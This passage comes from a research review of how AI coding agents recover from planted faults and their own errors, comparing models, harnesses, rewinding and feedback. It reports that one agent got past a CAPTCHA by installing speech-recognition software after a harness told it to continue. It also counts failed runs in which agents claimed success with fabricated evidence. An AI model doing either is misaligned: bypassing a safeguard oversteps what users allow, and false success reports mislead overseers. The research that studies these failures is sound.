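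The ordinary bug-fixing scores in OmniCode cover more tasks, some of them easier, so comparing them with these scores doesn't show how much the review helped. Sonwane and colleagues therefore compared results on the same tasks, with and without the wrong patch and review. Given both, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 15 Java tasks that it failed from the issue alone, and failed 4 that it solved from the issue alone. In C++ it gained 4 and lost 2, and in Python it gained 22 and lost 20. A split as uneven as 15 to 4 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, but the other two differences are within the range expected by chance.

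In OmniCode, DeepSeek-V3.1 did at least as well with a wrong patch and a review as with neither. It received the two together, so the effect of the review alone is unknown. In SWE-Residual and FixedBench, agents did much worse when they started from a wrong patch without a review. The review in OmniCode therefore probably offset most of the harm, partly because the agent learned from it that the patch was wrong. To confirm this, researchers would have to give agents the same wrong patches without the reviews.

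### Suggestions that point to the wrong file

Real feedback is sometimes wrong. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) studied this with fault localization tools, which list the parts of a program most likely to contain a bug. They gave the output of six such tools to three models, on 500 Python tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 854 Java bugs from Defects4J, an older collection.

Sometimes every file on the list was wrong. Across the 18 combinations of model, tool and benchmark, the agent began with one of the suggested files in 34.5% to 100% of these cases. Of the runs that did so, 34.8% to 95.9% later opened or edited a file that the human fix changes. Adding up the published counts shows that most of the variation in recovery came from the model:

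| Model | Cases with only wrong files | Began with a suggested file | Of those, later reached a correct file |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 543 | 71.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 507 | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 615 | 91.7% | 44.9% |

An agent can open the right file and still fail to repair the bug. The repair results cover a slightly different group of cases, in which the tool listed no correct location at its own level of detail, such as a function. In 16 of 18 combinations, the model repaired fewer of these bugs with the tool's suggestions than without them. The average loss was about 4 points, and the largest was 12.3 points, for GPT-5.6 Luna with one of the Python tools.

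The loss is probably causal, since each comparison covers the same bugs and Shi and colleagues sorted them by the tool's output rather than by whether the agent succeeded. The loss is fairly small considering how often agents followed the suggestions. An agent that opens the wrong file can see that the code there doesn't match the issue and keep looking, but a passing test that misses the fault gives it no similar sign that something is wrong.

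Shi and colleagues also read 40 runs with only wrong suggestions. In 17 of them the agent made its main edit outside the suggested code, and 13 of those succeeded. In the other 23 it edited the suggested code, and 9 succeeded. This is only a correlation, because agents may find it easier to leave a wrong location when the bug is easy. The nine successes show that some bugs have a valid repair outside the code that the human fix changed.

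Correct suggestions from the tools helped little. When a tool ranked a correct location first, success changed by −2.6 to +1.7 points. The tools tended to find bugs that agents could repair without help.

### Correcting one mistaken belief

The replays in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* gave the agent much more precise feedback. Four open-weight models each attempted 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and 188 of the 400 runs failed. In 127 of the failed runs, the researchers traced a defect in the patch to a false claim in the agent's reasoning. They found 182 such claims and corrected each one in a separate replay by sending the agent a message just before it submitted its patch.

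| Result of correcting one claim | Replays | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the linked defect | 162 of 182 | 89.0% |
| Passed more hidden tests | 34 of 182 | 18.7% |
| Solved the task | 21 of 182 | 11.5% |

The models could therefore usually turn an accurate explanation into a correct local edit. The two newest, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, did so in every replay. The revisions were small, with a median of 13 changed lines.

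The tasks mostly remained unsolved because the patches had other defects. Even when a single message corrected every linked claim in a run, only 22 of the 127 runs succeeded. In other cases the agent fixed a real defect that the hidden tests don't cover. In one task, only privileged users should be able to create certain reserved forum tags. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash guessed that a tag typed in capitals would count as a different tag. The forum converts tags to lower case before storing them, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing it in capitals. Correcting the guess closed this loophole but did not change the test results.

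The design supports a causal link between the message and the revision, with two reservations. First, it had no control message that only asked the agent to check its patch again, and FeedbackEval shows that even a bare message can lead to many repairs. A generic request would be unlikely to produce the specific fix in 89% of cases, but it might have solved some of the 21 tasks. Second, the researcher who had identified each false claim also judged whether the revision fixed the defect.

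It would be hard to tell which false claims matter without knowing the correct solution. An automated checker found about 26 false claims for every one that the researchers linked to a defect. At least one false claim also appeared in 96.7% of the successful runs, but the agent later corrected it or wrote a patch that didn't depend on it.

### Correct diagnosis and failed repair

*Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PROBE, a system that records what an agent did in a failed run, has a second model diagnose the failure, and turns the diagnosis into specific advice for one more attempt. Across 257 failed cases, PROBE's diagnosis was correct in 65.37%, but the agent recovered in only 21.79%.

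Only 102 of those cases involve software repair. Another 106 are office workflows, and 49 are faults in cloud services. The gap is even wider for the software repair cases, which come from SWE-bench:

| Feedback before the second attempt | Correct diagnosis | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's feedback only | – | 1.96% |
| Summary of the run recorded by AgentOps | 12.75% | 12.74% |
| Summary of the run recorded by LangSmith | 29.41% | 14.71% |
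| PROBE | 83.33% | 28.43% |

The agent, tasks and budget were the same in every condition, so the feedback caused the difference in recovery. PROBE's advice led to 29 recoveries, compared with 15 for the better of the two summaries.

It is less clear that the correct diagnoses caused the recoveries. Zhao and colleagues count a diagnosis as correct if it matches one of six broad categories that human reviewers had assigned, such as insufficient validation or a loop of unproductive retries. An agent can learn that it tested its work too little and still not know which line is wrong. This loose definition therefore explains part of the gap between diagnosis and repair.

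In Zhao and colleagues' results, agents sometimes recovered after a wrong diagnosis. Across all three settings, 35 failures involved the way the agent prepared or submitted its patch. PROBE diagnosed 12 of them correctly, but the agent recovered in 15, so at least three recoveries followed a wrong diagnosis. A second attempt can succeed by chance, or because general advice to check the work helps. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an accurate diagnosis is necessary but not sufficient for recovery, but these results contradict the claim that it is necessary.

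Shi and colleagues ran a cleaner test of how much a correct diagnosis helps. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna the true location of the bug, an explanation of its cause, or both. A model wrote each explanation after seeing the human fix and was instructed not to reveal the location or the repair. The middle column uses issues rewritten to remove clues about the location.

| Information added to the issue | SWE-bench Verified | Verified, location clues removed | SWE-Bench Pro, bugs only |
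|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 68.4% | 50.2% |
| Correct files | 74.2% | 72.4% | 52.0% |
| Correct functions or classes | 76.2% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| Cause of the bug | 77.8% | 75.4% | 52.9% |
| Correct functions or classes, and cause | 80.0% | 81.4% | 52.9% |

On SWE-bench Verified, telling agents both the location and the cause of the error raised their success rate by 6.6 percentage points, or by 13.0 when the issue gave fewer clues. The information caused these gains, and the larger one is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the 221 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the same information raised success by only 2.7 points, or six tasks, which could be due to chance.

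Even with the correct location and cause of the bug, the agent failed 20% of the Verified tasks and 47% of the Pro tasks. Some of those failures may be due to faulty hidden tests, but many probably come from mistakes in the edit. A correct fix changes an average of 3.85 files in these Pro tasks, compared with 1.25 in Verified, so an agent that understands the bug has more places to make a mistake in the Pro tasks.

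## How results differ between agent harnesses

No published experiment appears to test several models in several harnesses on the same bug planted in a repository. SWE-Touch and ImpasseBench each ran all their models in one harness, so they can compare models but not harnesses. In SWE-Shift, the harness changed along with the model. Huang and colleagues ran the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex app, the Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code app, and the open-weight models on their own servers.

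Most of what is known about harnesses and recovery comes from agents' ordinary errors, along with a few experiments on other kinds of damage.

### What the harness controls

A model can detect an error only from what the harness returns. The harness can pass back the error message from a failed command, but if a command hangs, it has nothing to return until a time limit stops the command. If the model calls an editing tool incorrectly, the error message must be precise enough for the model to correct the call. The harness also controls how much of the conversation is kept, whether the agent can return to an earlier state, and what ends the run.

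In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several harnesses, including OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents; PI, a minimal harness with four tools; and an agent they assembled from the openJiuwen framework.

| Feature | OpenHands | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command that never finishes | Stopped at a time limit | No default time limit | Stopped at a time limit |
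| Editing tools | One file editor | Separate edit and write tools | Separate edit and write tools |
| Long history | Kept in full, up to a million tokens | Compressed near the model's limit | Compressed when needed |
| Model's turn cut off by the output limit | Run continues | Run ends | Model continues from its partial reasoning |
| Other rules for ending a run | 500 steps, or repeated identical failures | No turn limit | Eight rounds, with a request to check the work before finishing |

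In all three harnesses, the model chooses each action. *Pairing Matters* (2026) also covers harnesses that move the model through fixed stages and control when the run ends. In these harnesses, a model that discovers a mistake late may be unable to return to an earlier stage.

### The same models in four harnesses

Li, Zhou and colleagues ran five models in these three harnesses and in DeepSeek Harness, on three benchmarks. The table shows what share of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 the models solved, with one run per task.

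| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% |

Claude leads GPT by five tasks in OpenHands and trails it by 19 in PI. The lead in OpenHands could easily be chance. But the gap between the models shifts by 38 points from one harness to the other, about three times the shift's approximate standard error, so the effect of the harness depends on the model.

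These are overall success rates, not recovery rates, and the harnesses differ in many ways. Some failures are also unrelated to how an agent handles mistakes. In 25 of Kimi's 62 PI runs on this benchmark, the connection to the model provider dropped during a turn, and the researchers scored those runs as failures.

### How agents respond to error messages

To look at recovery more directly, Li, Zhou and colleagues examined ten pairs of Terminal-Bench runs. In each pair, the same model attempted the same task in OpenHands and in PI. They recorded every failure signal the agent could act on and what happened next. In 180 of these 192 events, the model responded without a prompt from the harness.

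In 133 cases, the model responded to a failure signal by diagnosing the problem or making a targeted repair, which resolved the signal 116 times (87%). It changed strategy in 16 cases, always successfully, and repeated itself in 11, seven of them in a single run. In successful runs, the model responded to failure signals with diagnosis or repair 81% of the time, compared with 56% in failed runs.

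The 87% success rate is far higher than most of the recovery rates in earlier sections, but it measures something easier. An agent can resolve a signal just by getting past one error, while the experiments in those sections required a correct final program. The rate also excludes failures that produced no signal, such as hung commands and bugs that no test detects.

### A hung command with and without a time limit

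One pair of runs shows the effect a time limit can have. Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image and used the image editor GIMP from the command line. In both harnesses, its script had no command to quit GIMP, so GIMP kept waiting for more input.

In PI, Kimi's first GIMP command never returned because the shell had no default time limit and Kimi hadn't set one. Kimi received nothing more, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline without an output file.

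In openJiuwen, Kimi's first two GIMP commands crashed, so it simplified its script. The third attempt hung, and the harness stopped it after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi worked out that the script was missing the quit command. It then found that GIMP had already written the image, checked the result pixel by pixel, and finished the task in 11 minutes.

Kimi was not told about the error in the PI run, so that run doesn't show that Kimi can't recover from it. The openJiuwen run was also partly lucky, because the hung command had already done the work. A cleaner test would run the same harness many times with and without the time limit.

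On Terminal-Bench and a second benchmark, 34 runs in PI, just under 4% of PI's runs, ended in a command that never returned. Hung commands therefore explain only a small part of PI's failures. They also matter less when a model sets its own time limits, as GPT-6 Astra did for 56% to 67% of its shell commands in PI. Astra's highest scores on two of the three benchmarks were in PI.

### Rules for ending a run

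OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failing action. This can save money when the agent is stuck, but it can also end a run that one correct command would have rescued. The rule ended 55 runs across the three benchmarks, and only one scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi K3 had repeatedly called the file editor without supplying the text to write. Those 48 runs are 17% of Kimi K3's runs in OpenHands.

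In one run, Kimi had finished designing a repair to a payments program but then made the same incomplete call four times, and OpenHands stopped it before it had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen, where Kimi made its edits with different tools. Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest warning the model before ending the run but did not test this.

openJiuwen takes the opposite approach and encourages the agent to keep going. When the output limit cut off a turn, it had the model continue, and 48 of the 100 runs it resumed this way went on to score above zero. Some of them might have done so in another harness too.

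Before an agent finishes, openJiuwen also prompts it to check every requirement again. This prompt led to extra tests but did not decide the outcome in any of the pairs the researchers read. In one task, Kimi had to build a simulated game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. It compared two different frames, found no mismatched pixels and reported success. When prompted to check again, it spent seven more turns on the same faulty comparison. The hidden test found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. Kimi needed a different test, as did the agents whose tests and patches were based on the same misunderstanding.

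A harness that tells a model to continue can also override the model's sensible decision to stop. When GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, it asked the user to complete it. Two harnesses ended the run there, with a score of zero. A third, openJiuwen, twice sent a standard message to continue, and the model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version and completed the task. That run received full marks, although many users would prefer an agent that stopped. In ImpasseBench, by contrast, giving agents a tool for asking for help made them much less likely to use up their budgets.

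Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that three harnesses had different typical failures whichever model they ran. Goose tended to stop and report that it was stuck. The OpenHands SDK more often accepted a plausible but wrong patch or ran out of turns. OpenCode accepted only patches that passed its tests, but ran out of time more often. Vats and Golev conclude that users can trust OpenCode when it reports success. That probably doesn't hold for every model, since most of the patches that OpenCode submitted with an older Qwen model in the experiment by Lin and colleagues were wrong.

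### The same faults in Codex, OpenCode and Qoder

*Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents* (Gao, 2026) injected the same faults in three harnesses but did not measure repair. It gave agents a packaged set of instructions, called a Skill, for auditing small extracts from six repositories. The seven conditions were a clean run, faulty instructions, a missing resource, a failed command, a corrupted output file, an unverified result, and a result that conflicted with the verifier. It tested each combination of harness, extract and condition once, for a total of 126 runs.

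Gao asked whether an observer could reconstruct from each harness's logs what had happened and where the fault lay. The agents only had to return a specified record of the audit, and they did so exactly in 122 of the 126 runs. They didn't have to correct the faults, so this figure is not a recovery rate.

| Harness | Runs with the exact record | Skill visible in logs | Failure event in faulted runs | Failure event in clean runs | Fault located correctly |
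|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 of 42 | 0 of 42 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| OpenCode | 38 of 42 | 42 of 42 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| Qoder | 42 of 42 | 42 of 42 | 24 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 24 |

The faulted runs in the table exclude the two conditions that concern only how the result was verified. Qoder's logs contained a failure event in every faulted run and every clean run, so the event can't be used to tell them apart. The differences between harnesses reflect the logs and the software that read them, not how reliable the agents were. Comparing how often agents notice faults by counting logged failure events would be misleading, because it would suggest that Qoder always detected the fault and Codex never did.

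Each harness also ran a different model, so this experiment could not have separated the two even if it had scored repair.

### Missing information in several harnesses

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave the agent artificial tasks containing eight groups of three files. Each group depended on a random value stored in another file. The researchers deleted that file or replaced its contents with filler of the same length. The agent could not deduce the value, so the right response was to report that it was missing.

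Removing half the values cost every combination of model and harness about half its tests, and removing all of them cost it every test. This was inevitable, since nobody can guess a random value. What the agents did about the missing values is more informative. With all eight removed, the number of runs in which the agent reported that it was blocked ranged from none to all:

| Model and harness | Reported being blocked |
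|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-5, Codex CLI | 0 of 8 |
| GLM-5.2, OpenCode | 0 of 6 |

The first four rows share a harness, so the large gap between Opus and Haiku comes from the models. The last two rows change both the model and the harness. Mohammadi and colleagues treat reporting as a property of the model. Their evidence supports this well within Claude Code, but not for GPT-5 or GLM-5.2. In ImpasseBench, which used a different harness and different faults, a newer GPT model named the fault more often than any other model.

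They also ran Claude Sonnet in three harnesses on one task, updating a program whose files contained a lot of irrelevant code. It succeeded in one of six runs in Claude Code and in none of six in either Aider or OpenHands. Those success rates are too low to compare, but the failed runs passed 97% to 99% of the tests in Claude Code and 39% to 70% in Aider. In OpenHands, some passed 60% to 67% and others 96% to 98%. The harness may therefore affect how much of a task an agent completes even when it fails, although six runs per harness are weak evidence.

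### Rewritten code that still works

The best-designed comparison of models and harnesses, *A Jagged Frontier* (2026), changed the code in repositories without adding bugs. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues renamed variables, swapped the branches of conditions and added code that never runs, none of which should alter what the programs do. To check this, they applied each type of change to three projects, and every test gave the same result as before.

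Mahmud and colleagues tested four models in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-Bench Pro. Each model and harness combination attempted each task 20 times in the original repository and once in each of 20 rewritten versions. An agent has nothing to repair in the rewritten versions beyond the original issue, so the results measure sensitivity to distracting changes rather than recovery from a fault.

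Success fell in 13 of the 16 combinations, by at most 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in six. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent and 5.5 in OpenCode, while MiniMax M2.5 lost more in mini-SWE-agent (2.7 points) than in OpenCode (0.5). A model's robustness in one harness therefore poorly predicted its robustness in the other. However, the drops were small enough that some changes in rank would occur by chance, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the largest drop.

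Scores fell less on average in mini-SWE-agent, the simpler harness, than in OpenCode. The mean drop was 1.3 points versus 1.9 on SWE-bench Verified, and 1.9 versus 3.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The gap on SWE-Bench Pro is more convincing because mini-SWE-agent had the lower clean score there, so the difference can't be explained by stronger systems being more robust alone.

Some agents recognised that someone had tampered with the code. MiniMax M2.5 checked the history of one project, found that the changes were in the latest commit, and reverted them before making its fix. When a repository contained too much misleading code, agents reverted it so often that the researchers limited the amount of misleading code. Strange code can also lead an agent to dismiss a real warning. In one run, Kimi K2.5 saw a test fail, blamed a harmless rewrite that it had not made, and submitted a wrong patch.

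### Restoring an earlier state

A harness can also help by undoing an agent's mistakes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved the agent's conversation and workspace files at every step, so the agent could return to any earlier step with a note on what it had learned.

The test used 82 engineering assignments, each with five to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent was told the first requirement it had not met. The run ended when the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row. The errors were the agent's own, not injected. All the runs in this table used GPT-5.4.

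| Harness | Without rewinding | With rewinding | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 62.2% | 87.8% | 21 |
| FnCallAgent | 58.5% | 81.7% | 19 |
| CodeAgent | 67.1% | 82.9% | 13 |

Rewinding helped in all three harnesses, and by more than the seven-task gap between the best and worst of them without it.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had failed without rewinding and continued each one twice from the same point. In both continuations, the agent received a message about the repeated failure and a request to try something different. It recovered in 4 of the 50 runs when it could only carry on, and in 15 when it could rewind. A difference this large would occur by chance no more than about 2% of the time, regardless of how many runs recovered both ways.

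Rewinding the files and the conversation together matters. Rewinding only the conversation lowered success to 43.9%, from 62.2% without any rewinding. The agent no longer had a record of changes that were still in its workspace. Rewinding only the files gave 65.9%, and rewinding both without the note gave 51.2%.

The assignments probably favour rewinding, because many involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, such as overwriting a source file, and the agent learns from the feedback that it has failed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, rewinding raised success only from 78.7% to 83.1%, a gain of four tasks.

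Restoring a saved state can also restore a mistake. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) saved snapshots of the whole machine, including its databases and running programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 made five attempts at each of five Terminal-Bench tasks, with one million tokens per attempt. It succeeded in 17 of the 25 attempts when it started afresh up to three times, and in 6 when it branched from snapshots of a first run. Graviet works for Daytona, which sells the sandboxes used in the study, so this result went against the company's interest.

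The new agents often kept building on a wrong partial solution. They also inherited the machine without the earlier conversation, and some used much of their budget working out what had happened. AgentRewind partly avoided both problems because the agent chose where to return to and kept its conversation up to that point. It also had no token limit.

Snapshots helped when the useful progress lay outside the repository. In a task that Graviet and Shah built around a database, agents succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts from a full snapshot. They failed all five attempts when they started over and all five when given only the saved code changes.

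Public reports suggest that recovery features often fall short in ordinary use. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 accounts of people using these features in 38 coding harnesses and other agent systems. Recovery was full in 19 cases, partial in 54, and unsuccessful in 45. Resuming from a saved point worked fully in one of 27 reports, and undoing changes worked fully in one of 15. These figures are not failure rates, because 98 of the 128 reports rest only on GitHub issues, which people usually file when something goes wrong.

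Undo features have gone wrong in individual cases. One user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work with it. In another tool, Kilo Code, the revert command removed the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

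## Planted faults compared with agents' own mistakes

In ordinary use, coding agents mostly have to recover from their own mistakes. No published experiment appears to measure how often the same agent repairs planted bugs and its own bugs on the same tasks, so there is no direct test of whether success with planted bugs predicts success with its own. Indirect evidence suggests that planted bugs are often easier to notice and repair than the mistakes that make agents fail.

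### Why recovery may not carry over

A planted edit can contradict what the agent remembers of the file. In SWE-Touch, an agent that reread a function could find lines it had never seen. Rereading gives no such clue about an agent's own bug, because the bug matches what the agent remembers.

An agent's own bug also often comes from a false assumption that the agent still holds, and the tests it writes may rely on the same assumption.

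Models are less likely to reject a false claim openly when it appears only in their own reasoning. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, inserted errors such as 5 × 16 = 96 into models' reasoning and asked the models to check it. They then repeated the claim as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, the most effective of these formats raised the rate of explicit rejection by 23 to 93 percentage points. Part of the increase may come from stating the claim twice. Models also often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so the result is about noticing errors, not repairing them.

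Planted faults sometimes produce an error message, while an agent's own false assumption usually doesn't. Where the message appears can change how the agent responds. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave six open models a failed tool call that they only needed to repeat. When the error appeared in the tool's output, five of the six repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. The same five almost always repeated it when the researchers removed the failed call and restated the error in the user's message.

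Researchers also choose planted faults that have a known repair. An agent's own errors may not have one, and the agent may have made them because it doesn't know how to do the task correctly.

### Three points in a failing run

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, traced agents' own errors through 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs, of which 1,184 failed. The runs cover 89 tasks, seven models from 2025 and three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed every failed run and decided the final labels. They marked three points in each failure:

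| Point | Meaning | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that determined the eventual failure | 7 |
| Loss of any way back | The run shows no correct recovery after this | 12 |
| First visible sign | Something in the output reveals the error | 16 |

The decisive error usually came in the first third of a failed run, and the median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median gap between that error and the point where recovery became impossible was one step, although the median steps at which the two occurred were five apart. Recovery became impossible immediately in 39% of failed runs, while in 239 runs it remained possible for more than ten steps after the error.

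In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's Git repository. The command failed without printing anything, and GPT-5 took the lack of output as a sign of success and built a website in the wrong folder. The annotators judged that the decisive error came at step 2 and that recovery was no longer possible as of step 6. The first error message came at step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

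Even then, GPT-5 could probably have moved the files. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the second point marks where a particular run stopped showing any recovery, which doesn't prove that recovery had become impossible.

The causes they found support the concern about false beliefs. In 30.7% of failures, the agent's decisive error was acting on an unverified assumption. More broadly, the agent ignored, forgot or misread available information in 57.9% of failures and lacked the knowledge or skill it needed in 32.8%. A planted bug in otherwise familiar code doesn't test either problem very well.

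### Recovery in successful runs

Agents recover from many of their own errors. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of the successful runs, the agent overcame at least one error, usually within about five steps.

That figure leaves out the runs that failed, so it is not a recovery rate. It corresponds to about 433 successful runs with an error, while 1,184 failed runs each contain a decisive error. About 27% of all runs with an error therefore succeeded. This percentage is also of limited use, because the errors in successful runs may have been milder.

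In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) instead counted individual errors made by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help. In 172 of those recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised the error. For example, an agent that keeps switching between two product pages may simply choose the right one and move on. If coding agents behave similarly, counting only the errors they explicitly notice will miss some recoveries.

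### The cost of repairing the wrong problem

After the loss of any way back, only 18% of failed runs ended quickly. Zhao and colleagues classified each run by what the agent mainly did in its remaining steps, all of which they count as wasted:

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
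| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents wasted the most effort when they repaired the wrong problem. They noticed that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it, and kept making plausible repairs to code or settings that weren't at fault. These agents would score well on a benchmark that gives credit for noticing a problem.

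Outside monitoring did not solve the diagnosis problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs and judged whether each had already passed the point of no return. Given only the task's name, it identified 18.2% of the runs that had. Given the main requirements as well, it identified 28.8%. Without the requirements, a monitor can't tell when an agent is working smoothly toward the wrong goal.

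### Continuing a failed run from each saved state

An annotator who reads one failed run can't see what would have happened if the agent had continued differently. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this by restarting the agent from successive points in its own run:

1. They replayed the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and checked that the results matched.
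2. At chosen steps, they saved the environment and the conversation.
3. From each saved state, they let the agent continue many times with different random choices.
4. They ran the hidden tests on each result and used the share of successes as an estimate of the agent's chance of success from that state.

Let *h*ₜ be everything that has happened up to step *t*. The value of that state, and the loss at step *t*, are

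$$V(h_t)=\Pr(\text{success}\mid h_t,\ \text{remaining steps})\qquad\qquad \Delta_t=V(h_{t-1})-V(h_t)$$

*V* starts at the agent's ordinary success rate on the task and ends at zero in a failed run, so the losses across all the steps add up to the original success rate. If *V* starts at 60% and falls from 55% to 10% in one step, that step accounts for three-quarters of the loss.

The main experiment used Qwen3.6-27B on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 77 of the tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. The researchers studied tasks with two to six successes, because a failed run on one of those could plausibly have gone differently. The 21 tasks that qualified provided 47 failed runs, each with about 331 continuations.

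In 17 of the 47 runs, a single step accounted for at least half the drop in the agent's chance of success. In the other 30, the drop was spread over several steps. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started before a file search that led it to the wrong class, and in none of the 32 started afterward.

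Planted edits are seriously limited as a model of agents' own failures because they put the damage in the code. This agent had usually lost most of its chance of success while it was still reading, and the later bug came from a wrong idea it already had.

The continuations also cast doubt on labels made by reading a run. Four language models each tried to identify the first mistake, but at 66% of the steps they chose, the agent's chance of success did not fall. A human annotator did only somewhat better. The researchers tested 10 of the annotator's chosen steps, and the chance of success did not fall at 5 of them.

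Zhao and colleagues used two annotators per failed run and a different definition, so their labels may be better. Still, their median steps are best treated as descriptions in hindsight rather than measured causes.

In simulations based on the measured curves, the continuation method identified the exact step with the largest loss only 28% of the time. Later continuations also had fewer steps left, and 31% of all continuations ran out, so some of the measured loss comes from the shrinking budget. The finding that losses began early is more reliable than the location of any one decisive step, and it held in a second set of 60 failed runs by a smaller Qwen model.

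An agent that has made mistakes may do better by starting over. Shen and colleagues chose 30 points where a fresh start looked more promising than continuing. They restarted the agent eight times for each point, allowing only the steps that remained. The new runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. Choosing points this way may exaggerate the difference, because it favours those where the estimate for continuing happened to be low.

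### Correct patches that the agent destroyed

An agent can also solve a task and then break its own solution. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 16,758 runs with the reference patches for their tasks. For SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, they found 914 failed runs in which the agent had edited the right functions but submitted a wrong patch.

They classified 363 of these runs (39.7%) as coherence collapse, meaning the agent reached the correct code and then abandoned or broke its progress. In 266 of them, the agent edited the relevant file at least three times and none of those edits survived. In the other 97, an edit shared more than half its text with the reference patch, but the agent later overwrote or corrupted that edit.

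There is strong evidence that the agent had solved the task in only five cases. In each, the agent produced exactly the reference patch and later destroyed it, and the patch passed the hidden tests when Kim and colleagues restored it. Another 25 earlier edits were close to the reference, but a small difference can make a patch fail. The 266 runs with repeated edits may never have contained a correct solution, so "collapse" is too strong a word for many of them.

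Saving every version would have preserved the five correct patches, but the agent would still have had to choose the right version to submit. The researchers could identify the correct version because they had the reference. An agent would have to rely on its tests or its own judgement, which may have led it to replace the correct patch.

In these five failures, agents changed code that was already correct. Planted-bug experiments measure whether agents change faulty code, so an agent could get better at removing planted bugs and still make this mistake more often.

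### Defects outside the stated request

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents avoid defects that the task description doesn't mention. Its benchmark, Foresight-SWE, has 212 tasks from 35 repositories. Each comes from two real pull requests. The first completed a task but introduced a defect, and the second repaired the defect, typically about three months later.

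The agent receives only the first task. Hidden tests check both the requested change and the behaviour that the later repair restored. Across 11 models, agents completed the first task in 60.7% of cases, but both completed it and avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. About three-quarters of the solutions that completed the first task therefore failed the tests for the later defect.

In one task, agents had to change the order in which a Python library checks a class's fields and calls a user's function. That function could return a generator, which a program can read only once. In the new order, the library read it twice and got nothing the second time. A one-line change that stores the results would have prevented the problem, but all 11 models missed it.

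Patel and colleagues tested whether the repairs were too hard by describing the later defects to five of the models and asking for a fix. The models succeeded in 91.2% of cases. On the original tasks, the same five had completed the work and avoided the defect in only 19.9% of cases. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the models failing to think of the problem.

The 91.2% figure comes from a test in which the models started from the human developers' code and had a description of the defect, so it doesn't measure how well agents repair their own bugs. The test is closer to a planted-fault experiment in which the researchers tell the agent what they planted. The tasks are also unusually demanding, because human developers and reviewers had missed every one of these defects.

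The self-review condition comes closer to recovery, since the agent inspects a patch it has just written. The table shows the share of tasks in which each model completed the request, and the share in which it also avoided the later defect:

| Model and instruction | Completed the request | Also avoided the defect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary prompt | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompt to consider edge cases | 82.5% | 31.6% |
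| GPT-5.6 Sol, self-review | 69.8% | 24.1% |
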